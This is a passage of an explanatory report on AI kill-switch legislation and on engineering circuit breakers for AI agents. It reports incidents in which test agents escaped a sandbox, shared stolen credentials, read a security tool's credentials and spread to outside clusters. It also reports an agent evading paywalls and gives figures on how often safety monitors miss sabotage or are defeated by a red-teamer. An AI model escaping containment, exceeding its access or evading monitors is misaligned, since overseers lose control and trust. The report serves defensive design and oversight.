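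Even a bill without these obstacles would not have stopped the break-in, because OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on July 20, a week after the attack had ended. OpenAI would then have had 15 days, until August 4, to report it. An order could at most have sped up the shutdown of the research model, which OpenAI did not complete until July 25 or later.

Legislators could fix most of this by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment and by covering models that a company runs only internally. Excluding tests altogether is a mistake for a law about dangerous AI, because developers deliberately remove safeguards during tests. The exclusion does have a purpose, because without it a company that provoked a model into resisting shutdown in a sealed laboratory would have to report its own research as an incident, and might do less of it.

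On November 26, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to introduce it again.

### The other bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would apply earlier in development. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A new under secretary could license independent organisations to assess how companies respond to the risks they detect. These assessors could inspect a breaker before release if their instructions covered it. The two bills would complement each other, since an order to suspend development would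 have little effect if the company couldn't find everything it was running.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers covering risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, outlined a revision on November 19 that would keep state laws that are more protective, though no bill text had followed a week later.

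The AI Emergency Button Act is simpler. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said it would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The company would hold the switch. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected neither this bill nor two other AI bills to move soon. The next day, September 16, Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, and a single objection is enough to defeat such a request.

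Paul worried that the bill was too broad. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) quotes him asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. Thresholds like those in the AI Kill Switch Act would address much of Paul's objection, since few prescription tools earn $500 million a year.

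On September 24, Representative Thomas Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House. His press release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the same central duty as Kennedy's Senate bill, to install an emergency kill switch. The shared name and purpose suggest that the two are companion bills, the usual way to move one proposal through both chambers, but ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* calls the Senate bill separate. Both chambers would have to pass the same text before either bill could become law.

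The Stop Rogue AI Act focuses on the organisations whose networks agents run on. Its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop standards for discovering, verifying, monitoring and controlling agents. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* reports their concern that a hospital or utility may not know which agents are on its network, because employees or outside vendors can introduce them without telling anyone. OpenAI lost track of a checkpoint through the same weakness, and a hospital has far fewer specialists to search for an untracked agent. NIST's standards are generally not binding until a law, regulator or contract adopts them. They could still help breaker design more than a legal duty alone, because they can specify how to build and test a stop.

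### California's two attempts

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to have a "full shutdown" capability in place before training any model that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a set amount of computing. A full shutdown meant stopping the training itself and every copy or derivative under the developer's control. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill would have covered a research model that nobody outside the company could use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether anyone was using them in risky settings.

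Newsom's executive order of September 18, 2026 addresses independent verification, in which someone other than the developer checks the developer's claims. The AI Kill Switch Act has no comparable check before an emergency. The order has less force than SB 1047 would have had, because a governor can direct state agencies but generally needs a statute to impose new duties on private companies. The value of verifying a circuit breaker also depends on what the verifier does. Triggering OpenAI's automatic stop during a harmless run might have revealed its fault, but reading the shutdown procedure would not have.

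### Europe, Britain and China

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a binding rule on stop buttons. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Article 14 requires the stop only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and it doesn't require separate equipment for it. None of the American bills described here is known to require a safe state, though the AI Kill Switch Act comes close by providing for backup systems.

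The EU AI Act requires makers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market and to show that they meet the Act's requirements, including Article 14. A maker who has never tested the stop button would struggle to show this. But the Act sets no maximum failure rate or stopping time, so one successful laboratory test of the button might be enough.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even if they had been in force, they would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market. General-purpose models like OpenAI's fall under a different chapter, which does not require a stop button. The European Commission can ask the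 developer of such a model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses.

Britain's NCSC advised in August 2026 that stopping an agent may need to include cutting its network access and its links to its model. A company could fully comply with the AI Kill Switch Act without considering either. The NCSC has no power to order a shutdown, but its advice is more useful to an engineer than most of the legislation.

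China's emergency-response guidance for generative AI services is also a recommended practice. It covers how providers prepare for and handle security incidents, so it is more like an incident plan than a specification for a circuit breaker. Regulators' power to compel a stop comes from separate rules from 2023, which let them order a provider to suspend a generative AI service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious.

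### Who should be able to order a stop

Kennedy and Lieu agree that AI companies should have kill switches, but Lieu wants the federal government to have clear authority to shut down a rogue model, while Kennedy wants no government in charge of the switch. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds. Anadolu points out that under Lieu's bill, the company would carry out the order itself, and Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers.

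One argument for government orders is that companies have commercial reasons to delay a shutdown. Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, but that result is little help in deciding who should control it.

A better argument for the AI Kill Switch Act is that the government will intervene even without it, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. It based that order on export law, an approach Lieu's office calls awkward. The Act would at least require a finding that an incident had occurred, a proportionate response and a report to Congress, and it would provide a route to court.

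However, the bill gives the Secretary broad discretion. A system pursuing a goal that nobody intended counts as a loss-of-control scenario, however little harm it causes. According to FOX 13 Seattle, Anthropic disclosed in October that one of its agents had evaded online paywalls during internal testing. Similar behavior in ordinary use could arguably qualify as loss of control. An official could then threaten a company with a shutdown over a trivial incident, for reasons unrelated to safety, and the company would have to comply before any court heard its case. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would use such switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

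A government order is also too slow to serve as a circuit breaker, because an agent may have hours to act while three senior officials confer. Such an order should be used when a danger lasts for days and the company refuses to act. For that purpose, the arguments for a backup power seem stronger than those against it, provided that Congress limits the power to cases of actual or imminent serious harm. The company must remain responsible for the automatic stop under either the senator's or the representative's plan.

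Any shutdown mechanism that responds to outside orders also creates a security problem. A critic quoted by Computer Weekly warns that criminals could steal the switch, hold it for ransom or fake an order, and calls for serious authentication and auditing. To limit the damage from a fake order, the company could agree on contacts with the department in advance. When an order arrives, the company could throttle the system at once, then confirm the order with a known official through a separate channel before shutting the system down.

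## Specifying what must stop, how fast and how reliably

Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the EU AI Act sets a stopping time or a maximum failure rate, so developers have to choose both. They should do so in a written specification before they build the breaker. The specification lists the events that require a stop, what must stop in each case, the state everything should end up in, the time allowed, and how often the breaker may fail.

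Many organisations that already run agents seem to have skipped this work. In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, reported by ITPro, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Vendors who run surveys tend to find problems that their own products address, but this figure was well above the 60% that Kiteworks had forecast.

### Listing the dangerous events

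People often list dangerous events just after an accident, and the list then covers little else. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, did this in 2011. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US markets regulator's order sanctioning the firm, a trading desk kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. It did not consider how to stop bad orders from its other systems. Ten months later, one of those systems sent millions of bad orders, and Knight lost over $460 million.

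A better entry describes what an observer would see, whatever the cause. Knight's entry could have been "the system sends more orders than it needs to fill customers' orders". For an AI developer, "an agent under test exchanges data with a machine outside the sandbox" covers a stolen password, a badly configured firewall and a flaw nobody has thought of yet.

The next step is to list everything that must halt in each event. This includes running programs, *queued jobs* waiting for a free server or a scheduled time, and *sub-agents*, which an agent starts to do part of its task and which may run on other machines. The list should include their credentials, including any that the agents found or created themselves. It should also include actions that have already reached other systems. The table gives four illustrative entries.

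| Dangerous event | What must halt | What a halt leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| An agent under test reaches a machine outside its sandbox | Every run of that test, queued runs, sub-agents, the network route, all credentials the agents hold | Accounts the agents created, programs they started on outside machines |
| An agent that pays invoices pays someone who is owed nothing | The agent, its scheduled payments, its sub-agents, its access to the payment service | Payments in progress at the bank, altered supplier records |
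| A customer uses a hosted model to prepare a cyberattack | The customer's sessions, keys and queued requests, and any linked accounts | Everything the model has already produced for the customer |
| An intruder copies a model's weights | The transfer, and the account that made it | Any complete copy outside the company |

The right-hand column often takes the most work. In the invoice case, Gulf News notes that the business would have to find out whether each payment was pending, completed or still possible to stop. The specification should therefore record how to cancel an action in each outside system, who can do it, and when it becomes too late. At Knight, it was already too late when the system stopped sending orders. The firm was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and about $3.15 billion of unintended short sales, and its loss came from those positions.

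No breaker can deal with the last entry once the copy is complete, because the developer doesn't control the computers that hold it. The specification should state this, so that whoever approves the system knows that safety in this case depends entirely on preventing the theft.

### The safe state and the order of stopping

For the invoice agent, the safe state might be that no new payments leave, the bank is holding the pending ones, staff have a list of everything the agent did that day, and a person can still pay an urgent bill by hand. Turning the agent off would achieve only the first of these. Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can make a problem look finished while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

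A reasonable order for reaching the safe state is:

1. Block new starts, by freezing the queue and disabling any supervisor program that restarts what has stopped.
2. Cut the agents' network connections and revoke their credentials.
3. Pause the running agents and sub-agents, keeping the contents of their memory.
4. Cancel or hold the actions that have already reached other systems.
5. Copy the evidence, then shut down whatever the responders no longer need.
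6. Confirm the stop from outside, for instance from the network's own traffic records and the bank's list of payments.

Blocking new starts comes first because otherwise the later steps have to be repeated for every agent that restarts. Cutting the network comes before pausing the agents because one firewall rule can isolate hundreds of agents at once, while pausing them individually may take minutes. If the time budget is very short, software can carry out the first three steps simultaneously.

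The order has exceptions. If a model is driving a vehicle, another system has to take over before anyone disconnects the model. Revoking every credential for the payment service could lock out the responders who need to cancel payments, so they need separate accounts that no agent has ever used.

The evidence should include the agents' transcripts and memory, network logs, a list of the credentials they used, and the exact checkpoint and settings they ran on. Shutting a program down erases its memory, which is why responders pause the agents before shutting them down. But responders should not delay the first two steps to collect evidence, since an agent that is still connected can do more damage and may tamper with the records.

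Services that depend on the model need a *fallback*, such as an older model, a simple rule, a person, or a message that the service is closed. In ITPro, Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper, advises organisations to record which models and providers each important process relies on. He thinks smaller companies are at greater risk, because many of them are likely to depend on the same few models. An older version of the same model is the easiest fallback to arrange, but it may share the fault that caused the stop. The person approving the breaker should ask whether anyone has run the service on its fallback for a full day.

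The specification also needs conditions for restarting. Gulf News suggests checking unfinished transactions, correcting records and finding out whether scheduled work is still active. It also suggests agreeing in advance who can approve a restart.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off two models for every customer, three days after releasing them. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5, which had the same underlying model and fewer restrictions, was for selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time to bar foreign nationals, and could comply only by cutting off everyone. The stop was total for these two models, but Anthropic's other models kept running.

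The government reportedly demanded an even faster stop. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an unnamed Anthropic source said the government had called at 1 p.m. and given the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The source said the caller cited a national security threat without explaining it. But Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that administration officials told Politico they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and that the order was a last resort.

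Both accounts could be accurate. Either way, Anthropic missed the 90-minute deadline, and users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m., roughly four and a half hours after the written order. The interval may include time spent on legal advice and deciding what to do, so it doesn't measure how fast Anthropic can switch off a model. A company that wants to meet a 90-minute deadline should decide beforehand who may accept such an order and what proof they need.

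The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The stop therefore lasted 19 days, 18 of them before the controls were lifted.

Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Nearly all of them lost access for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. The disruption could have been much worse. Fable was three days old, so few businesses can have depended on it, and customers could go back to an older Claude model. After a year, many more services would have relied on Fable, and some might no longer have worked with an older model.

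The withdrawal suggests several additions to a specification:

- **Ways to divide the users.** Anthropic lacked a switch for the group that the order named. A developer can list the divisions it might need, such as country, customer, product or type of request, and check that its systems record each of them.
- **Access for responders.** The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who may have included people with the skills to investigate the reported flaw. Each essential responder needs a substitute who would keep access under such an order.
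- **A halt to automatic deletion.** Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can study *jailbreaks*, which are ways of bypassing a model's safeguards. If it deletes the data on schedule, records from launch day would have expired on July 9. Had the dispute lasted two weeks longer, some of the evidence might have disappeared before it ended.
- **Grades of severity.** The government had been told of a jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. On that view, the withdrawal was a false trip. Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, as it explains in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. If each grade on the scale leads to a set response, a narrow jailbreak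 could lead to a narrow restriction.

The models returned in stages. The government first approved Mythos 5 for US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts this group at over 100 companies and federal agencies. A restart plan can likewise begin with users the developer can identify and the outage harms most.

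### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the start of dangerous behaviour and serious harm. A breaker has to complete four steps within it:

**detection + decision + action + time to take effect < time to harm**

Detection ends when a monitor raises an alert, decision ends when a rule or a person orders the stop, and action ends when the commands have gone out. The last step, in which the commands take effect, is easy to overlook. Commands can take minutes to reach every server, and some services keep accepting an agent's existing login until it expires. A cautious builder assumes that these steps will be slow and that harm will come quickly, because a breaker that is only fast enough on average will often be late.

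The time to harm depends on which harm the builder is considering. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides catastrophes into stages, including the first failure, its spread, the failure of intervention and the loss of any chance to recover. Smaller incidents also have stages, and the time budget should end at the last point where a stop would still prevent the harm.

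OpenAI's newer rule can allow an hour before a pause. With that delay, a pause would have come about twelve hours before the July agents controlled several Hugging Face clusters. It would have come more than half an hour too late to stop them sharing credentials, which they did 26 minutes after first extracting confidential data.

To stop credential sharing, a builder might allow five minutes for detection, one for the decision, two to send the commands and ten for them to take effect. That adds up to 18 minutes and leaves eight in reserve. The decision would have to be automatic, because one minute is not enough for an engineer to wake up and read an alert.

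### Knight Capital: $460 million in 45 minutes

Knight's second accident began with an incomplete software update. The firm used eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. A technician copied new code to seven of them and missed the eighth, which still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once turned on this function. When the market opened on August 1, 2012, the eighth server started running the old function, which no longer kept count of the shares already traded. The server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and about four million trades.

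Senior staff noticed unexpected positions building up at the opening, so detection took very little time, and the firm lost the 45 minutes in the later steps. Staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from because the account holding them also collected trades from other sources. The monitoring display lagged under the load and did not show the limits it was supposed to help enforce. Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the system was still trading, and one of their attempted fixes was to remove the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This returned those servers to the faulty version and activated the old function there too.

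Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. At that rate, it would have lost about $610 million under a rule that allowed an hour before a pause. The same rule might have been fast enough if Knight had acted on an earlier signal. From 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function in an error message. Knight had not set up the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

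An automatic limit would have been much faster than any of this. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have passed the limit in roughly one second. Even a limit a hundred times higher, with few false alarms, would have tripped within a minute and a half. Knight knew how to build such a stop, because some strategies in one of its trading groups already shut down automatically when they lost too much.

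The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. They could have disconnected it without knowing the cause and looked for the fault afterwards. This is a strong argument for giving an AI breaker a default action that works without a diagnosis.

### Google Cloud: a prepared switch that took 40 minutes

Google had a switch ready when much of its cloud service failed on June 12, 2025. According to Google's incident report, reproduced on the status page of its customer Ventrata (*Google Cloud APIs Degradation*, 2025), the fault was in software that checks whether each incoming request has permission and is within its quota. Google had added a feature to this software two weeks earlier, along with a "red button" to turn the feature off. A policy entry with blank fields then made the software crash repeatedly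 around the world. The outage affected Spotify and some services of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*.

The bad policy entry spread worldwide within seconds. Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The red button was ready after about 25 minutes, and Google finished rolling it out within 40. So about three quarters of the time went on carrying out the fix and waiting for it to take effect, after the engineers knew the cause and which button would fix it.

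Sending a stop command just as fast would shorten the last step, but a false trip could then disable every server within seconds. A mistake in data sent that fast can do the same, so Google now plans to spread such data gradually and catch errors on the way. One compromise is to use the fast channel only for the command "stop" and send everything else by the slow one.

| Case | Detection | Decision | Action and taking effect | Total |
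|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | At the market's opening | No rule on when to disconnect | One remedy spread the fault | About 45 minutes |
| Google Cloud, 2025 | 2 minutes | 8 minutes, to find the cause | 15 minutes to prepare the switch, 15 to roll it out | About 40 minutes |
| OpenAI, September 20, 2026 | Up to 15 minutes | 3 minutes, to acknowledge the alert | Automatic stop failed; manual stop took about 2.5 hours | Under 3 hours |
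| A rule that allows an hour before a pause | Up to 30 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | No limit | Over an hour |

The outage lasted well beyond the 40 minutes in some places. In Google's larger regions, so many copies of the checking software restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all depended on. Engineers had to slow the restarts, and one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. For the same reason, a restart plan for thousands of agents should bring them back in batches.

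As one of its repairs, Google plans to make the checking software *fail open*, meaning that requests go through if a check breaks. This helps keep customers' services running, but if a circuit breaker relies on the cloud provider to refuse an agent's requests, the agent might carry on whenever the check is broken. The specification should state, for every outside service in the stopping path, whether a fault there leads to a stop.

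### How often the breaker may fail

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the breaker fails when needed. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, groups these probabilities into four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Demands missed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
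| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |

To set a target, the developer divides the number of missed stops it can tolerate in a year by the number of demands it expects. Suppose it expects two demands a year and can tolerate one missed stop a century, or 0.01 a year. The target is 0.01 ÷ 2 = 0.005, or one failure in 200 demands, which is within the range for SIL 2.

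Whether a breaker meets the target depends heavily on how often someone tests it. The failures that matter most are hidden ones, such as a revoked permission that the stop command needs, because nobody repairs a fault they don't know about. If hidden failures occur at random times and each test finds them all, a failure stays hidden for half the test interval on average. This gives a simple approximation:

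**average probability of failure on demand = hidden failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2**

Suppose a breaker develops 0.1 hidden failures a year, or one a decade. With yearly tests, its average probability of failure is 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.05, ten times the target. With monthly tests, it is 0.1 × 1/12 ÷ 2, or about 0.004, which meets the target. At two demands a year, monthly testing reduces expected missed stops from about one a decade to less than one a century with the same equipment.

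Visible failures matter much less than hidden ones, provided that staff repair them promptly or stop the AI system in the meantime. If a breaker is visibly out of action for 2 hours and 40 minutes, the time Google's slowest region took to recover, that adds only about 0.0003 to the average for the year. A hidden fault that lasts a month adds about 0.08. Knight moved its share counter in 2005 and did not test the old function afterwards, so the resulting fault stayed hidden for seven years, until 2012.

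The formula also assumes that a test exercises everything. Suppose the monthly test finds only 90% of hidden failures and a full test every three years finds the rest. The average probability of failure rises to about 0.019, nearly four times the target, mostly because of the failures that the monthly test misses. This is why end-to-end tests matter, since a monthly test that sends the stop command but never checks whether the agents stopped may leave out the part most likely to fail.

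The target also applies to the whole breaker, and the failure probabilities of its three parts roughly add up when they are small. A monitor that misses one dangerous event in 50 puts the breaker's failure probability at four times the allowed 0.005, even if the other two parts never fail. Two breakers together can be more reliable than either alone, but only if they are independent.

A developer should be careful about calling the breaker in this example SIL 2. The standard applies the table above only to systems that face at most one demand a year. For more frequent demands, it limits dangerous failures per hour, and 0.1 failures a year is slightly too many even for SIL 1. The standard also sets requirements for design and development, so a low failure rate alone would not qualify the breaker for a SIL. The calculation for two demands a year is still sound, because the monthly tests come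 much more often than the demands.

### Why these rates are hard to justify for AI

Manufacturers of shutdown valves can estimate failure rates because thousands of similar valves have been in service for years and wear out in similar ways. Software doesn't wear out, and a monitor that can't recognise a certain kind of attack will miss it every time. Monthly tests with other kinds of attack won't reveal the fault. Engineers call such faults *systematic*. A random failure rate describes them poorly, so IEC 61508 deals with them mainly through requirements for designing and checking the software.

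The calculation also treats the demand and the breaker's failure as unrelated. But a capable agent, unlike a pressure surge, may deliberately interfere with the mechanism meant to stop it. On July 19, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. If the behaviour that creates the demand can also disable the breaker, the chance of failure could be far higher than routine tests indicate.

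Even the number of demands is a guess. OpenAI's account of its 2026 incident includes at least five occasions between late May and July 19 that arguably called for a stop, a rate of more than 30 a year. They came from an unusual set of tests, so the rate for most systems is probably much lower. But at 30 demands a year, limiting missed stops to one a century would require a failure probability of about 0.0003 per demand, which is about fifteen times stricter than the target in the example.

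AI systems also change much faster than process plants. A developer may replace the model, the monitor and the server software several times a year, and each change can introduce a fault that earlier tests could not have found. So the developer should repeat the end-to-end test after every such change, as well as monthly.

Another problem is that a failure rate covers only the controls that someone thought to include. Before Knight's losses in 2012, its compliance staff had listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the system that sent the orders malfunctioned. Even an excellent reliability figure for the listed controls would not have measured that risk.

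The calculations are still useful for choosing a test interval and comparing designs. They are most believable for the simpler parts of the breaker, such as the firewall rule, credential revocation and the heartbeat, because a developer can trigger these hundreds of times and count the failures. For the monitor, reporting which dangerous behaviours it caught in tests, and how often, is more honest than turning the result into a SIL for the whole breaker. If the case for releasing a system depends on a failure rate of one in 200 and nobody can support that figure for the monitor, the developer should reduce the harm a missed stop could do, for example by giving the agent fewer credentials or a lower spending limit.

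## Choosing the signals that trip the breaker

The monitor is the hardest part of a breaker to rate because it has to detect danger, while the other parts only have to respond to it. Builders can make the monitor easier to rate by choosing signals that it can detect reliably. There are four main kinds of trigger, and most breakers need more than one.

| Trigger | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
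|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | An agent contacts a machine that isn't on its permitted list | Fast, cheap and easy to test | Misses harm done within the limits |
| Classifier | A second AI model scores an agent's actions for signs of sabotage | Can catch harm that nobody listed in advance | Misses some cases and raises false alarms |
| Missing heartbeat | The monitor hasn't reported for 60 seconds | Catches failures of the breaker itself | Trips on ordinary network faults |
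| Human decision | An engineer stops a run after a call from another company | Can draw on any evidence | Slow, and may never come |

A forbidden connection is a nearly ideal signal because an agent in a sealed test has no good reason to reach an outside machine. Nearly every trip will be justified, and most of the exceptions will reveal a badly configured network that needs fixing anyway. Spending and rate limits, which TechTarget gives as typical triggers for automatic breakers, are less clear-cut because heavy legitimate use can look like a runaway loop. A developer can set these limits slightly above the highest figures seen in normal use, and cap the daily total as well as the rate per minute.

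Limits can't detect harm that looks like ordinary work. A coding agent that quietly weakens a security check makes the same kind of edit, at the same speed, as one doing its job. Catching it takes a classifier that reads what the agent did.

The heartbeat covers the breaker's own failures. TechTarget advises locking or restricting an agent when its kill switch loses contact with it. The detector needs a heartbeat too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the logging along with the blocking, so there was no record of flags that could have revealed the gap. Anthropic later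 reviewed stored conversations and found no sign of concerning misuse, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's report on the security blog ai.rud.is.

This fault affected only one group of users, so a signal confirming that the classifiers were switched on somewhere would not have exposed it. A better heartbeat is a harmless test message that the classifier should flag, sent regularly along every route that real traffic takes. If the flag doesn't come back, the breaker should treat that route as unmonitored and stop traffic on it.

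People can act on evidence that no sensor collects, such as a call from a company whose servers are under attack. TechTarget treats the manual button as a last resort for faults that the automatic responses miss. That is reasonable, as long as calling it a last resort doesn't make staff hesitate to press it.

### When nearly every alarm is false

When dangerous runs are rare, even an accurate classifier can raise far more false alarms than true ones, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. Suppose a company runs agents 100,000 times a day and one run in a million is dangerous. The classifier catches 90% of dangerous runs and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of safe ones. Over ten days, it examines a million runs and raises about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones. That is about 1,100 false alarms for each true one.

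A second check can examine only the runs the classifier flagged. Suppose it confirms 90% of true alarms and 1% of false ones, and its errors are unrelated to the classifier's.

| Over ten days | Classifier alone | With the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs caught, on average | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 10 |
| False alarms for each true one | About 1,100 | About 12 |

The second check makes human review practical. If each alarm takes half an hour to review, the classifier alone would create 50 hours of work a day, while both checks together would create half an hour. But the second check also discards some true alarms, which lowers overall detection from 90% to 81%.

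One in a million may be too high an estimate for ordinary work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic was looking for models that had reached the open internet. Even if 400 of the 481 million transcripts had shown such behaviour, the rate would have been below one in a million.

An alarm is more likely to be right during a dangerous test. According to ai.rud.is, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026 with normal safeguards removed, and in ten of those runs agents acted against real targets on the internet. At that rate, the same classifier would catch nine of the dangerous runs and raise about 0.1 false alarms, or about 80 true alarms for each false one. An alarm that staff could reasonably doubt in everyday work should therefore stop a test of this kind at once. On June 27, however,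 OpenAI's staff let a test of hacking ability continue after an alert.

The harm from a false trip also depends on how much it stops. If each false alarm pauses a single run, 100 a day will interrupt 0.1% of the company's work, which it might well accept. If each one halts the whole service, even one a day is far too many. Halting the service therefore requires stronger evidence than pausing a single run, which a weak signal can justify.

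### Voting among detectors

A breaker can also combine several detectors by vote, as process plants and reactors commonly do. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of dangerous runs and falsely trip on 1% of safe ones.

| Rule for tripping | Dangerous runs missed | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, no vote | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | About 3% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% |
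| All three | 27% | 0.0001% |

Suppose a breaker has three detectors, each of which independently misses 10% of dangerous runs. If any one detector can trip the breaker, the breaker misses a dangerous run only when all three detectors miss it, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1%. But each detector adds its own false trips. If two detectors must agree, a false trip requires two of them to err at the same time, but the breaker misses a dangerous run whenever at least two detectors miss it. The probability of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

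At 100,000 runs a day, a breaker that trips when any one of three detectors fires produces about 3,000 false trips, while one that requires two to fire produces about 30. Requiring two of three also produces fewer false trips and fewer misses than using a single detector, and it lets staff take one detector out of service without disabling the breaker. If the breaker counts the absent detector as a vote to stop, either of the other two can still trip it.

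All of these results assume that the detectors make independent errors, but three copies of one classifier would make many of the same mistakes. If none of the three can recognise a kind of behaviour that makes up 5% of dangerous runs, no voting rule can bring the miss rate below 5%. Detectors are more likely to fail independently if they use different evidence, such as network traffic, the agent's transcript and its spending records.

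### What Anthropic's monitors caught

Published results from Anthropic suggest that a monitor's errors can be far from independent across repeated trials. According to Axios, the company tested its monitoring on 40 simulated cases in ten trials. The monitoring caught 8 cases in every trial and missed 20 in every trial. Its average detection rate must have been between 23% and 47%, depending on how often it caught the other 12. Axios also gives a detection rate of 50%, which presumably counts every case caught at least once.

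After ten attempts, the monitor had still not caught 20 of the 40 cases. If the attempts had been independent, even a 23% chance of detection on each would have left only about three uncaught. Running the same monitor again would help with the 12 cases it sometimes caught, but probably not with the 20 it never caught.

Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 contains much better figures for the AI model that monitored its coding agents. The monitor caught 91% of 187 simulated cases, 98% of another 46, all of a further 37, and all five transcripts of real work that staff had modified to test it. Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* from the same month repeats these results. The 40 cases were probably harder, since Axios describes them as specially designed. Anyone who saw only one set of results would badly misjudge how good the monitoring was. Catching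 all five modified transcripts proves little by itself, because a monitor that catches only 60% of such cases would catch all five about 8% of the time.

Those February rates cover only the first step, in which the monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model then excluded common false alarms, other software summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had not tested how many true alarms the second model discarded. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, criticises the company's reporting for this reason and recommends publishing the share of simulated attacks that reach a human reviewer.

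Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a small test of this kind. Staff added five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, and the later filtering, which removes 95% of flags, kept four of them. But in real use, it discarded flags on two incidents in which the model had inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The report also describes a test in which a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitoring. The current monitor largely held up against about three quarters of the medium-effort strategies, but it caught almost nothing when the tester used the best one.

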